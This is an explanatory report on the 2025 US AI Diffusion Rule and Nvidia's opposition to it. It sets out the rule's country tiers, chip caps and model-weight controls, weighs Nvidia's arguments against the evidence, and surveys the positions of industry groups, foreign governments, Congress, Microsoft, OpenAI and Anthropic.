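# Nvidia's opposition to the 2025 US AI Diffusion Rule

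## What the AI Diffusion Rule would have required

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, was a US regulation on exports of advanced AI chips and the most capable AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls within the US Commerce Department, issued it a week before President Biden left office. The rule would have required an export licence, meaning government permission to send a controlled item abroad, for advanced AI chips going to any country. It would also have capped how many chips most countries could buy. Nvidia, the American company that sells most of those chips, opposed the rule from the day BIS announced it. In May 2025, shortly before companies would have had to comply, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's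 summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS said it would formally repeal and replace the rule later.

### From China controls to a worldwide system

US controls on AI chips began in October 2022, when BIS started requiring a licence to send advanced chips, and much of the equipment for making them, to China. BIS said it was worried that Chinese military and intelligence services would use the chips to design weapons, speed up battlefield decisions and run mass surveillance. In October 2023 it revised the technical thresholds and extended the requirement to other countries of concern. It also began requiring a licence to send certain chips anywhere in the world if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. These controls rested on the view that even a small number of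 chips could do harm in the wrong hands. They did not limit how many chips a company in a country such as Brazil or Poland could buy.

By January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to control large numbers of chips in other places too. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of advanced chips running together for months, so an agency that controls where big clusters go has some control over who can build such a model. BIS gave several reasons for requiring a licence worldwide instead of lengthening the list of suspect countries. One was diversion, in which chips sold lawfully to one buyer are passed to another who isn't allowed to have them. BIS cited press reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed, but it didn't estimate how many chips had reached China this way. A worldwide licence requirement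 would also show the government where the chips were and who was using them.

Another reason was data centre security. A thief who copies a trained model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, has the whole model and can send it anywhere. BIS therefore wanted large clusters abroad only in low-risk countries or under security conditions it had set. Remote access was a related gap, since a Chinese company can rent computing power in a third country and use it over a network without importing any chips. BIS addressed this in the conditions it attached to the chips.

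### Three groups of countries

The rule covered advanced chips, which it defined by "total processing performance" (TPP), the measure of computing power used in US export rules. A chip counted as advanced if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and it had enough computing power per unit of area. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, were not covered if their TPP was below 4,800. At or above that level, an exception let companies export them without a licence to every country except Macau and those under arms embargoes.

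The rule's requirements for data-centre chips depended mostly on the buyer's country. People commonly describe three tiers of countries, although the rule's text does not use the word "tier".

The rule put eighteen allies in its top group: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies in these countries could keep buying chips without a licence or a cap if they signed a one-time certificate. They had to promise not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group, and not to rent them to such companies for training a model above the rule's threshold for controlled models. The exception depended on ownership as well as location, so a German subsidiary of a company from the United Arab Emirates could not use it.

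For Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, the most restricted group, BIS kept its existing presumption of denial. The rule made its largest changes for the remaining countries, a middle group that included most of the world's countries, among them India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and Brazil.

Each country in the middle group would have received the same allocation, a total of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, whatever its size. BIS would have presumed approval of licence applications until the chips licensed to a country reached the cap, and would have refused further applications after that. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances about protecting the chips could have had its country's cap raised by up to 100 percent.

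The rule exempted small orders from the licence requirement. Any buyer outside the arms-embargoed countries could have received up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year under a licence exception, as long as the chips came directly from an exporter and not through a distributor. BIS would have counted purchases at the level of the ultimate parent company, so a large firm could not have increased its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries. These orders would not have counted towards a country's cap, which covered only licensed chips. A separate exception let private companies receive chips for development, manufacturing or storage, to avoid disrupting supply chains that ran through capped countries.

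### The two kinds of validated end user

Larger buyers could apply to become validated end users, data-centre operators that BIS approves in advance to receive controlled chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS had opened the programme to data centres in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule split it in two.

Companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 allies were eligible for universal status. This single approval let a company build data centres almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, provided it gave BIS 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new site. In return, the company had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power inside the United States and the allied countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside them. An American company also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. An American cloud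 company with the equivalent of a million Nvidia chips could therefore place no more than 250,000 in the capped countries combined and 70,000 in any one of them.

National status was open to companies from the capped countries too, but each approval covered a single country and came with an allocation for the company there. The allocation started at 633 million TPP in the first quarter of 2025 and rose each quarter to 5.064 billion in 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set this schedule so that the resulting clusters would be about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it expected the most advanced models to need. Chips that went to either kind of validated end user did not count against the country's cap, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

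To qualify, an operator had to meet the US government's "FedRAMP High" standard for cloud security and have an outside assessor certify this every year. Its core server areas could have no windows, and it needed either round-the-clock guards or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. It also had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or certain networking equipment from Chinese companies. Applicants for national status had to list their current and potential customers and explain how they could prove that the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. Neither kind of operator could train a model above the rule's threshold outside the United States and the allied countries without permission, or rent out chips for that purpose to a company from outside those countries. Renting chips to run a finished model remained legal.

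### What the caps meant in Nvidia chips

TPP is hard to picture, so it helps to convert it into the H100, the Nvidia data-centre chip that had done much of the work of the AI boom. The formula in the rule is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Nvidia's specifications for the fastest version of the H100 list about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a figure that already includes the 2. Nvidia's marketing uses a higher number that counts the speedup from skipping zeros in the data, but the rule required exporters to ignore that speedup. The chip's TPP is therefore 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the threshold of 4,800.

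Dividing the limits by that number gives:

- Country cap: 790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 49,900 chips over three years
- Small orders: 26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 1,700 chips per buyer per year
- National validated end user, early 2025: 633,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 40,000 chips
- National validated end user, 2027: 5,064,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 320,000 chips

Most of these figures are so close to round numbers that officials probably chose the limits in H100s and then converted them to TPP. But a fixed TPP cap allows fewer chips as chips improve. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so the country cap would have covered about 21,900 of them.

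Suppose a data-centre company headquartered in Brazil wanted 20,000 H100s in early 2025, with a combined TPP of about 316 million. The small-order exception would not have covered the order, which was nearly 12 times the yearly limit.

The company could have applied for an ordinary licence, with a purchase order attached. BIS would have started from a presumption of approval, but the order would have used 40 percent of Brazil's cap on licensed chips through the end of 2027. The licence would generally have lasted a year, so the company could not easily have reserved chips for later. If the Brazilian government had given the assurances the US government wanted, the cap could have doubled to just under 100,000 chips.

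National validated status would have suited the company better. Its order was only half of the opening allocation and would not have counted against Brazil's cap, and the company could have grown to 320,000 chips by 2027. But the status would have been difficult to get. Besides the security conditions, one paragraph of the rule required an arrangement between the two governments for eligibility, while another provided only that the United States might seek assurances first. A company in a country with poor relations with Washington could have failed to qualify for reasons unrelated to its own security.

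Failing that, the Brazilian company could have rented computing power from an American cloud provider. A provider with universal status could have placed up to 7 percent of its worldwide computing power in Brazil and leased capacity to the company for almost anything short of training a frontier model. For a very large provider, 7 percent was more than Brazil's entire cap. The rule therefore allowed a lot of computing power in the capped countries, but much of what it allowed most easily was for American and allied companies.

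### Closed model weights

The rule also created a new BIS control on the weights of "closed" AI models, those whose developers do not publish the weights, if training had used 10<sup>26</sup> or more computational operations. Sending such weights abroad would have required a licence, and BIS would have presumed denial for companies headquartered outside the United States and the 18 allies. The control was strict because a single stolen copy of the weights can be duplicated without limit. Companies from the United States and the allies could have used a licence exception to store weights almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries, if they met security conditions.

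In the rule's example, a simple model with N weights takes 2N operations to run one item of data forward through the model and 4N to correct the weights afterwards, so training on D items takes 6 × N × D operations. A model with 500 billion weights would therefore reach the threshold after about 33 trillion items, which for a language model are words or pieces of words. To prevent evasion, BIS generally required developers to add in another closed model's training if more than a tenth of their own model's training used unpublished data generated by that other model.

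Models with published weights were exempt. BIS judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for now, and knew of none that had passed the threshold. Closed models were also exempt if they needed less training than a model as capable as the best published one, since there would be little reason to steal a model weaker than one available for free. The threshold for controlling closed models would therefore have risen as open models improved. BIS placed no new restrictions on using the strongest models through an app or API.

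### The timetable and Nvidia's position

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) made the rule public on 13 January 2025, and the text appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's daily journal, on 15 January. It was an interim final rule, which takes effect when issued and is opened to public comment afterwards. US export law allows this without the usual notice period. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply and to send comments, and until 15 January 2026 to meet some of the security conditions, but BIS would count chips against the caps from 13 January 2025.

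Few companies had as much at stake as Nvidia. Outside estimates generally put its share of the AI chip market above 80 percent, though the company did not publish a figure. In its annual report for the fiscal year that ended on 26 January 2025, Nvidia reported revenue of $130.5 billion, including $115.2 billion from its data-centre business. Customers with billing addresses outside the United States accounted for 53 percent of total revenue.

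That percentage is a poor guide to how much the caps would have cost. Taiwan, with 16 percent of revenue, was one of the exempt allies. China, with 13 percent, was already under tighter controls. Singapore, which was in the capped group, appeared to provide 18 percent, but Nvidia said that customers centralised their invoices there and that under 2 percent of its revenue came from goods shipped there.

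## Nvidia's arguments, checked against the rule and the evidence

Nvidia responded to the rule on 13 January 2025, a few hours after the announcement, with a statement by Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs. Finkle called the rule "misguided" and a "regulatory morass", and accused the Biden administration of trying to "rig market outcomes". With Trump due to take office a week later, Finkle credited the first Trump administration with laying the foundation for American success in AI and said he looked forward to "a return to policies that strengthen American leadership".

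This was a new tone for Nvidia. The company had usually left public arguments over policy to its trade associations, according to *Nvidia lashes out at Biden's last-minute export controls on AI chips* (Goldman, 2025). It spent only $90,000 on lobbying in Washington in 2022 and $500,000 in 2023. As recently as December 2024, when BIS tightened controls on chipmaking equipment, chief executive Jensen Huang told an interviewer that "interactions with the administration have been great".

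Finkle's history was selective. He wrote that the federal government had for decades "wisely refrained" from dictating how companies design, market and sell mainstream computers, but it had long limited computer exports by performance. President Clinton's 1995 rules sorted countries into four tiers, and in 1999 one of the limits applied to an Apple desktop, the Power Mac G4, until the government raised it. The US also began restricting semiconductor exports during the first Trump administration, according to the BBC's *Nvidia boss calls US chip policy a 'failure'*. Finkle was more accurate in calling the rule unprecedented, because Washington had never before capped how many chips a friendly country could buy.

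Finkle never mentioned smuggling, although BIS gave the diversion of chips to China as a main reason for the rule. He also said nothing about the 18 exempt allies or the exception for small orders, and he proposed no other way to keep China from getting the chips.

### "In secret and without proper legislative review"

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published no draft, so the public could not comment before the rule came out. But Nvidia already knew about the rule and had lobbied against it unsuccessfully, along with Microsoft and Oracle, according to a New York Times report cited in *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker 'looks forward' to Trump's return* (Dangor, 2025). BIS wrote that it had spent the previous year studying the question with the Defense, Energy and State departments and the intelligence agencies. The Biden administration also indicated that it had consulted Trump's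 incoming team, according to the law firm Clifford Chance.

Congress did not vote on the rule, and the law did not require it to. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Trump signed, lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issue export controls without proposing them first, as it did with the China controls of October 2022. BIS held an online public briefing two days after announcing the rule, and its docket shows 67 comments. Before the comment period ended, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody can say whether the comments would have changed it.

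Finkle could have made a better complaint about costs. In the rule's section on regulatory burden, BIS estimated that companies would have to file about 800 more submissions, but it did not estimate lost sales. It also did not analyse the effect on small businesses, which was not required because it had skipped the proposal stage.

### Chip design and gaming PCs

Finkle wrote that the rule would give officials control over how American companies design and market chips, computers and even software around the world. Read literally, this was wrong, because the rule governed exports. Nvidia could still have designed any product it wanted and sold it in the United States without limit.

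Export thresholds do influence chip design. Nvidia made the H20, a weakened data-centre chip for China, to fit under earlier limits. Marketing mattered too, because BIS was stricter with chips "designed or marketed" for data centres than with other chips of the same power. But BIS had introduced that distinction in October 2023, so Nvidia's complaint was mostly about older rules.

Finkle wrote that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs". On the day of the announcement, PC Gamer's *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions* gave a first impression that only two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 and the new RTX 5090, might be affected.

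The arithmetic supports this. The RTX 4090 can perform about 660 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 660 × 8 = 5,300. The RTX 5090's is about 6,700. Both are above 4,800, the level at which the rule began to cover gaming cards. The RTX 5080, the next card down in the new range, has a TPP of only about 3,600.

The full control entry in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) confirms that even the two most powerful cards qualified for the licence exception for chips not meant for data centres. A shop in Warsaw could therefore have imported RTX 5090s without a licence, and they would not have counted against Poland's cap. Exporters already had to notify the bureau at least 25 days before shipping such cards to China, and the rule only added questions to the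 form.

A narrower version of Finkle's claim is true. Nvidia told investors in a securities filing that the rule covered nearly all its data-centre products, according to 3DTested's *US AI Diffusion Policy may harm Nvidia's sales*. These included the H100, its successors and the L4, a small data-centre card built around the same processor as one of Nvidia's mid-range gaming cards. The L4 has a TPP of only about 1,900, but it has enough computing power for its chip area to count as advanced. The rule therefore covered some of the same processors that gamers had at home, when Nvidia sold them for data centres. It did not cap the sale of gaming PCs, which is what most readers would have taken Finkle to mean.

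### Security and smuggled chips

Finkle's boldest claim was that the rule would "do nothing to enhance U.S. security". That could be true only if almost no chips were leaking to China, or if licences would not have reduced the leakage.

On 17 May 2025, Huang said there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted (Droulers, 2025, *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*). He pointed out that one of Nvidia's newest systems weighs nearly two tons, which makes it hard to smuggle in a bag. But smugglers don't need the newest systems, and they can send heavy equipment by ordinary freight with false papers.

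There was already evidence of smuggling when Huang spoke. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal had described an "underground network" taking Nvidia chips into China, whose sources included sellers in Singapore, as Goldman noted. In June 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist published *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Nobody has a reliable count, but that median is nearly three times the number of chips, counted in H100s, that the rule would have let a capped country license over three years.

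Criminal cases have since confirmed some of the trade. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

It is harder to say how much of this the rule would have stopped. Before the rule, an exporter could generally send any number of H100s to a buyer in Malaysia without a licence, unless the buyer had a parent company in China or another embargoed country. Under the rule, BIS would have seen the buyer's name on every large order. Exporters would also have had to report shipments under the small-order exception once those shipments passed 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

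The exception still left room for cheating. Ten front companies that hid their common owner could have bought 17,000 H100s a year between them without applying for a licence. They would have had to sign false certificates, but smugglers already forge documents. The rule would probably have made large-scale smuggling slower and easier to trace, so "nothing" is too strong. How large the effect would have been is unknown because BIS never ran the system.

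### Huang's case for selling widely

Finkle also wrote that the rule would weaken American competitiveness, but he did not explain how. Huang did so in May 2025 at Computex, a computer trade show in Taipei, after the Trump administration had said it would not enforce the rule. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025), Huang called the rule "exactly wrong for America".

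Huang argues that when more people own a company's chips, more developers write software for them, and better software then attracts more buyers. He credited this cycle for Nvidia's success. Its best-known result is CUDA, the software that programmers use to run their code on Nvidia chips. If Washington turns buyers away, they may go to Huawei, the Chinese company that makes Ascend AI chips, and the cycle may start to benefit China. Huang told reporters that the United States should therefore "maximize and accelerate our diffusion, not limit it" (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

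As evidence, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in four years, according to a transcript in Tom's Hardware's *Export control was a failure* (2025). He said Chinese companies had taken the rest, and he thought the controls had given them the motivation and government support to develop faster. BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO praises Trump move to scrap some AI export curbs* (2025) presented these remarks as an attack on the AI Diffusion Rule.

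But the rule could not have caused that loss. Its caps had never applied to anyone, and it did not change the restrictions on China. Huang's figures show what may happen when the US restricts sales to a country with a large chip industry. Brazil and Poland have no company comparable to Huawei, so they would have had to import Chinese chips, and China may not have had any to spare.

The rule was a fairly small part of Huang's argument. When the Stratechery interviewer suggested that scrapping it got Nvidia halfway to what it wanted, Huang said it was about 10 percent. The other 90 percent was access to China, a market he valued at about $50 billion a year. His largest financial complaint was also about China. He said the Trump administration's April 2025 block on H20 sales there had forced Nvidia to write off $5.5 billion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) later gave him part of what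 he wanted by agreeing to consider some H200 sales to China case by case.

Huang's claims about Chinese chips are also in tension. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, complained that Huang describes Nvidia's chips as far better while also saying that China can make all the chips it needs. If Nvidia's chips are far better, a country that can't buy them loses something, which is the point of an export control. Huang can answer that Chinese chips are worse now but will improve faster if they have more customers. That argument is reasonable, but it is a long-run forecast that his market-share figures don't settle.

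Nvidia made the argument more carefully to its investors. In its February 2025 annual report, it warned that the rule, unless changed, would require licences worldwide for its main data-centre products, and that export controls could push customers towards foreign competitors. Companies can face penalties for misleading investors, so these warnings deserve more weight than Finkle's statement. But risk disclosures describe what might happen, and Nvidia did not estimate how many sales it would lose because of the caps.

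### Whether Huawei could have filled the gap

For Huang's warning to come true while the caps were in force, Huawei would have needed a lot of chips to export. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Trump appointee in charge of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. The rule would have let four capped countries license about that many chips in total, counted in H100s, and more than a hundred countries were capped.

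Other estimates were higher. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. But Nvidia was growing too, and each new generation of its chips was much more powerful than the last. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total output of computing power was about 5 percent of Nvidia's that year and would fall to about 2 percent by 2027.

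Huawei's known efforts to sell abroad were small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026, and the government withdrew the announcement within a day. Those chips would have been about 6 percent of what Malaysia could have licensed from American suppliers under its cap.

Given these figures, a rapid switch to Huawei is unlikely before the end of 2027, the last year for which BIS had set caps. They are weaker evidence about the 2030s, because a government that feels Washington has rationed its chips might start planning for another supplier long before that supplier is ready.

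Chinese influence could also have spread through software. The rule controlled powerful closed models, including those that foreign companies trained with American chips, but not open models. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned that this would encourage capped countries to turn to open models, and described China as the leading contributor to them. This is a stronger objection than the one about Huawei's chips, because anyone can download a Chinese model and run it on whatever hardware they have.

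### The defence of the rule

The rule's defenders also started from America's lead in chips, but they wanted to use it as leverage. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, explained in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) that as long as the United States makes the chips everyone wants, it can offer countries and companies access in return for better security and closer alignment with American standards. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the aim was to keep the frontier of AI in the United States and among close allies while still letting the rest of the world "get the hardware that they need" (quoted by Dangor).

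Heim recognised that the rule would be complicated to run and might drive countries towards other suppliers. So he and Huang disagreed largely about timing. Washington can set conditions without losing many customers if China is many years from exporting good chips in large numbers, but if China is only two or three years away, those conditions give buyers a reason to switch just as Chinese chips become available. Production estimates from 2025 support Heim's view, at least for the three years that the caps covered.

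The defenders had another good reply to Huang. Companies in capped countries could still have rented computing power from American cloud providers. Those providers would probably have used Nvidia chips, so the companies' developers would have kept writing software for Nvidia's platform. Nvidia might have lost some sales to the caps but remained the standard platform.

Renting would not have satisfied governments that wanted to own their data centres. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were the clearest examples. Both had plenty of money and energy, and in May 2025 both had plans for very large sites using Nvidia chips. They could have afforded to help a rival supplier grow, or they could have accepted strict American security conditions to get the better chips sooner. The Trump administration dropped the caps before either country had to choose.

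## Who sided with Nvidia and who defended the rule

Many companies and governments besides Nvidia opposed the rule, some before it came out. A draft of more than 200 pages leaked in December 2024, and on 20 December five technology trade associations asked the White House to reconsider it. They included the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), whose members earn more than 99 percent of the American chip industry's revenue, and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), which represents companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

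In their letter, SIIA's *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024), the associations argued, as Nvidia later did, that caps would send buyers to Chinese suppliers. They also doubted that BIS had the resources to run a worldwide licensing system, which Nvidia's statement did not mention. And they objected that BIS had classed the rule as "not economically significant" when the AI industry was worth many times the $200 million threshold. The threshold applies to a rule's yearly effect on the economy, not the size of the industry, but the rule would probably have crossed it anyway, since $200 million buys only about 8,500 H100s.

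ITI went furthest in opposing the rule. Freifeld reported for Reuters that its chief executive, Jason Oxman, urged the Biden administration on 7 January not to issue the rule at the last minute. Five days later, Dangor noted, Oxman asked congressional leaders to overturn it if Trump did not. Several of ITI's largest members buy Nvidia's chips in huge numbers and wanted to be free to install them abroad.

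### The chip industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), to which Nvidia belongs, sent its formal comment to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) on 15 April 2025, a month early, to give the Trump administration time to act before the compliance date. SIA asked for a "rethink" and offered to help with a replacement (Semiconductor Industry Association, 2025). Its comment included details that Nvidia's statement lacked.

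Some of its best points were about the caps, which would have given India and Luxembourg the same allocation. Companies would have had a reason to apply early and ask for more chips than they needed, partly to keep rivals out. A replacement for a broken chip could also have counted as a new one.

SIA also warned that BIS might count the same chip several times. Under a separate BIS rule from January 2025, factories had to presume that many unfinished chips were advanced data-centre chips. In SIA's example, chips with a combined TPP of 0.9 million passed through several countries during manufacturing and used up 2.7 million TPP of those countries' caps. The AI Diffusion Rule's manufacturing exception would probably have exempted many of these shipments from the caps, but SIA pointed out that it did not cover repairs or refurbishment.

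SIA's comment was partly inaccurate. It said more than twenty NATO allies were in the capped group, but there were 19. It also warned that one giant cloud company could use up a country's whole cap. That could have happened only if the company relied on ordinary licences, because chips for validated end users did not count toward the cap.

SIA disagreed most sharply with the cloud companies. It complained that universal validated status would create a "global oligopoly" of a few large providers, and reminded BIS that people can use chips remotely in ways chipmakers cannot control. Chipmakers generally do better with many customers than with a few very powerful ones, so SIA had a commercial reason to object to a system that favoured the largest clouds. Lisa Su, chief executive of the rival AI chipmaker AMD, later told a Senate committee that the company was "happy" to see the rule go, according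 to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls*.

### Oracle and the cloud providers

Oracle, an American software and cloud company, attacked the rule earlier and more colourfully than Nvidia. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president, began with *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (19 December 2024). He argued that a country short of American chips could match their performance by connecting more of the weaker chips that Chinese companies would gladly sell. This can work in principle, but it takes more electricity and many extra chips, and Huawei had few to spare.

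In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (January 2025), Glueck accepted controls on using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and on training frontier models abroad. Nvidia had offered no such concession. Glueck objected that BIS had regulated almost the whole cloud business to reach those few uses. Banks, hospitals and software companies all rent AI chips, and the cloud provider keeps possession of the chips and can see where they are.

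Much of this argument concerned the conditions for universal validated status. Oracle's existing data centres abroad did not meet the FedRAMP High security standard, because the US government had written it for its own sensitive data. Glueck later added that the standard required data centres to be under US jurisdiction, so no ordinary foreign site could comply. If BIS had applied that requirement literally, the status would have been useless for its intended purpose.

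Glueck was less careful with the limits on where a provider could put its computing power. In *America Last?* (February 2025), Glueck divided the 25 percent allowed in all capped countries combined by the 7 percent allowed in any one of them, got about 3.6, and concluded that the rule shrank 143 countries to "three and a half". But 7 percent was a maximum, so a provider could have put 1 percent in each of 25 countries. Buyers in the others could still have imported chips themselves.

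Glueck wanted the government to withdraw the rule and start again with a published proposal and public comment. Globes' *US chip export rules cancellation unlikely to help Israel soon* reports that Oracle had a lot at stake, including a $6.5 billion data-centre project planned in Malaysia. The limits were also harder on Oracle than on its largest competitors because they were percentages of each company's own computing power, so a smaller provider would have reached 7 percent with a smaller site.

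### Governments in the capped group

Foreign governments mostly objected to how the rule treated them. On the day BIS announced it, the European Commission's *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* said the EU was "not a security risk" and should be able to buy American chips without limits. The rule capped chip sales to 17 of the EU's 27 members and exempted the other 10. Members of the European Parliament worried that this would divide the EU's single market, according to the Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025).

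Poland had stronger diplomatic than practical grounds for complaint. Its digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said that Washington had not warned a "loyal ally" about the decision, according to the Polish news agency PAP (*Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions*). But a deputy minister, Dariusz Standerski, said that Poland was using less than 10 percent of its new limit, according to Notes from Poland (2025). That is fewer than 5,000 H100s. Standerski expected the rule to harm Polish AI only after 2026.

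By March, Standerski was calling the decision "irresponsible" but saw "a big chance" that the Trump administration would move Poland into the top group. Gawkowski had already raised the matter with Vice President JD Vance in Paris, according to a Reuters report carried by Froggyweb.

A leaked draft of the rule had included Switzerland and Poland among 20 favoured countries, but BIS removed them before publication without explaining why. The Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, told a newspaper that it would be an "own goal" for the United States if Switzerland lost access to the chips, because Swiss researchers used them for work that Americans needed (Swissinfo). Switzerland also hired Akin Gump, one of Washington's largest lobbying firms.

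Three weeks after taking office, the Trump administration was still defending the limits to Israel, a close ally. Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, for a waiver in February. Lutnick made no promises, according to Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver* (2025), which described the immediate damage to Israel as mostly reputational. A senior Trump official told the Israeli press that the administration could not "make exceptions right now" because the issue was too important to US security (The Jerusalem Post).

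Nvidia wanted far more than these governments did. Moving Poland, Switzerland and Israel into the exempt group would have met most of the governments' demands without repealing the rule, and more than a hundred other countries would have stayed under caps.

### Microsoft, OpenAI and the case for a larger top group

Microsoft wanted changes too, but it didn't ask for repeal. In a February 2025 blog post, its president, Brad Smith, supported strict security standards for data centres abroad but objected to the limits on how much computing power American companies could place in friendly countries, including Poland, Switzerland, India and Israel. Microsoft was a likely candidate for universal validated status, and it could have gained from a rule that dropped the limits but kept the security standards, which smaller rivals would have struggled to meet.

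OpenAI told the White House in March that it wanted to keep the three tiers but put many more countries in the top one. The top tier would have included countries that committed to using AI democratically, and the middle tier those that had failed to stop diversion to China. OpenAI sold its services worldwide and relied on other companies for computing power, so it gained from a large American-led market but had less reason than Nvidia to care who owned the chips.

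OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded closer to Nvidia's position in May, after news that the administration would drop the rule. He told the Senate that "winning diffusion" was a better aim than stopping it, but added that this "doesn't mean there's no guardrails".

The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended a similar compromise. It wanted to keep some form of tiers, treat India, Israel and Poland better, do more about smuggling, and use chip access as a bargaining tool with countries that had ties to both Washington and Beijing. This would have addressed the allies' complaints while keeping the information BIS expected to get from licences.

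### A divided Congress

On 11 April 2025, seven Republican senators asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule and propose an alternative before the compliance date. In their letter (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule*, 2025), they repeated the industry's warning about cheap Chinese substitutes and objected to Israel's place in the capped group. They also wrote that only the 18 countries in the top tier would have access to American technology, although the same paragraph described how other countries could buy it.

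Two House Republicans, Rich McCormick and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick on 30 April. Their argument was the closest to Nvidia's, because they worried that lost foreign sales would leave chip companies with less money to develop the next generation of chips. But they also wanted a policy that prevented diversion to China, and said they would accept either withdrawal of the rule or fundamental changes to it (Office of Representative McCormick (2025)).

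Other Republicans supported the rule. On 2 January, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on competition with China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, had urged the Biden administration to go ahead with it. They argued that China was evading export controls worldwide, through foreign subsidiaries and rented computing power, so the United States needed "a global answer". They acknowledged that people could reasonably disagree about the draft's complexity.

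Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi also wanted stricter conditions. In the letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025), they proposed denying advanced chips to any country that housed a Chinese military base, and restricting closed model weights in any that hosted Huawei's cloud equipment. Nvidia feared that conditions would drive countries towards China, but they thought demand for American chips was strong enough to draw countries away from it.

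Some of this support outlasted the rule. In July 2025 Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren and Republican senator Mike Rounds asked for a replacement that would keep most of the computing power for training frontier models in the United States and set strong security requirements for data centres abroad (Warren and Rounds).

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, was the rule's most prominent corporate defender. On 29 April 2025 it told BIS to keep the rule and not to pause it, even while making changes. It expected a delay to set off a rush to stockpile chips through third countries. As evidence of earlier stockpiling, its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cited a report that Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20 chips before a new restriction stopped the sales.

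The company proposed three changes:

- Countries in the middle group could get more chips if they had good data-centre security and signed agreements with Washington to prevent smuggling. Countries with a high smuggling risk would have to sign one before hosting a data centre with more than 50,000 American chips. They would have to align their export controls with those of the United States, act against smuggling and remote access by China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.
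- BIS would lower the limit of about 1,700 H100s on orders that needed no licence. Anthropic did not name a new figure.
- BIS would get more money and staff for enforcement.

The second proposal addressed a real weakness, though Anthropic described it loosely. Its blog post *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) warned that smugglers could make several purchases just under the limit. But the limit was a yearly total for each parent company, so smugglers would have needed separate front companies to do this. Trump officials were considering a similar change at the time, and one source told reporters that the limit might fall to 500 chips (CTech).

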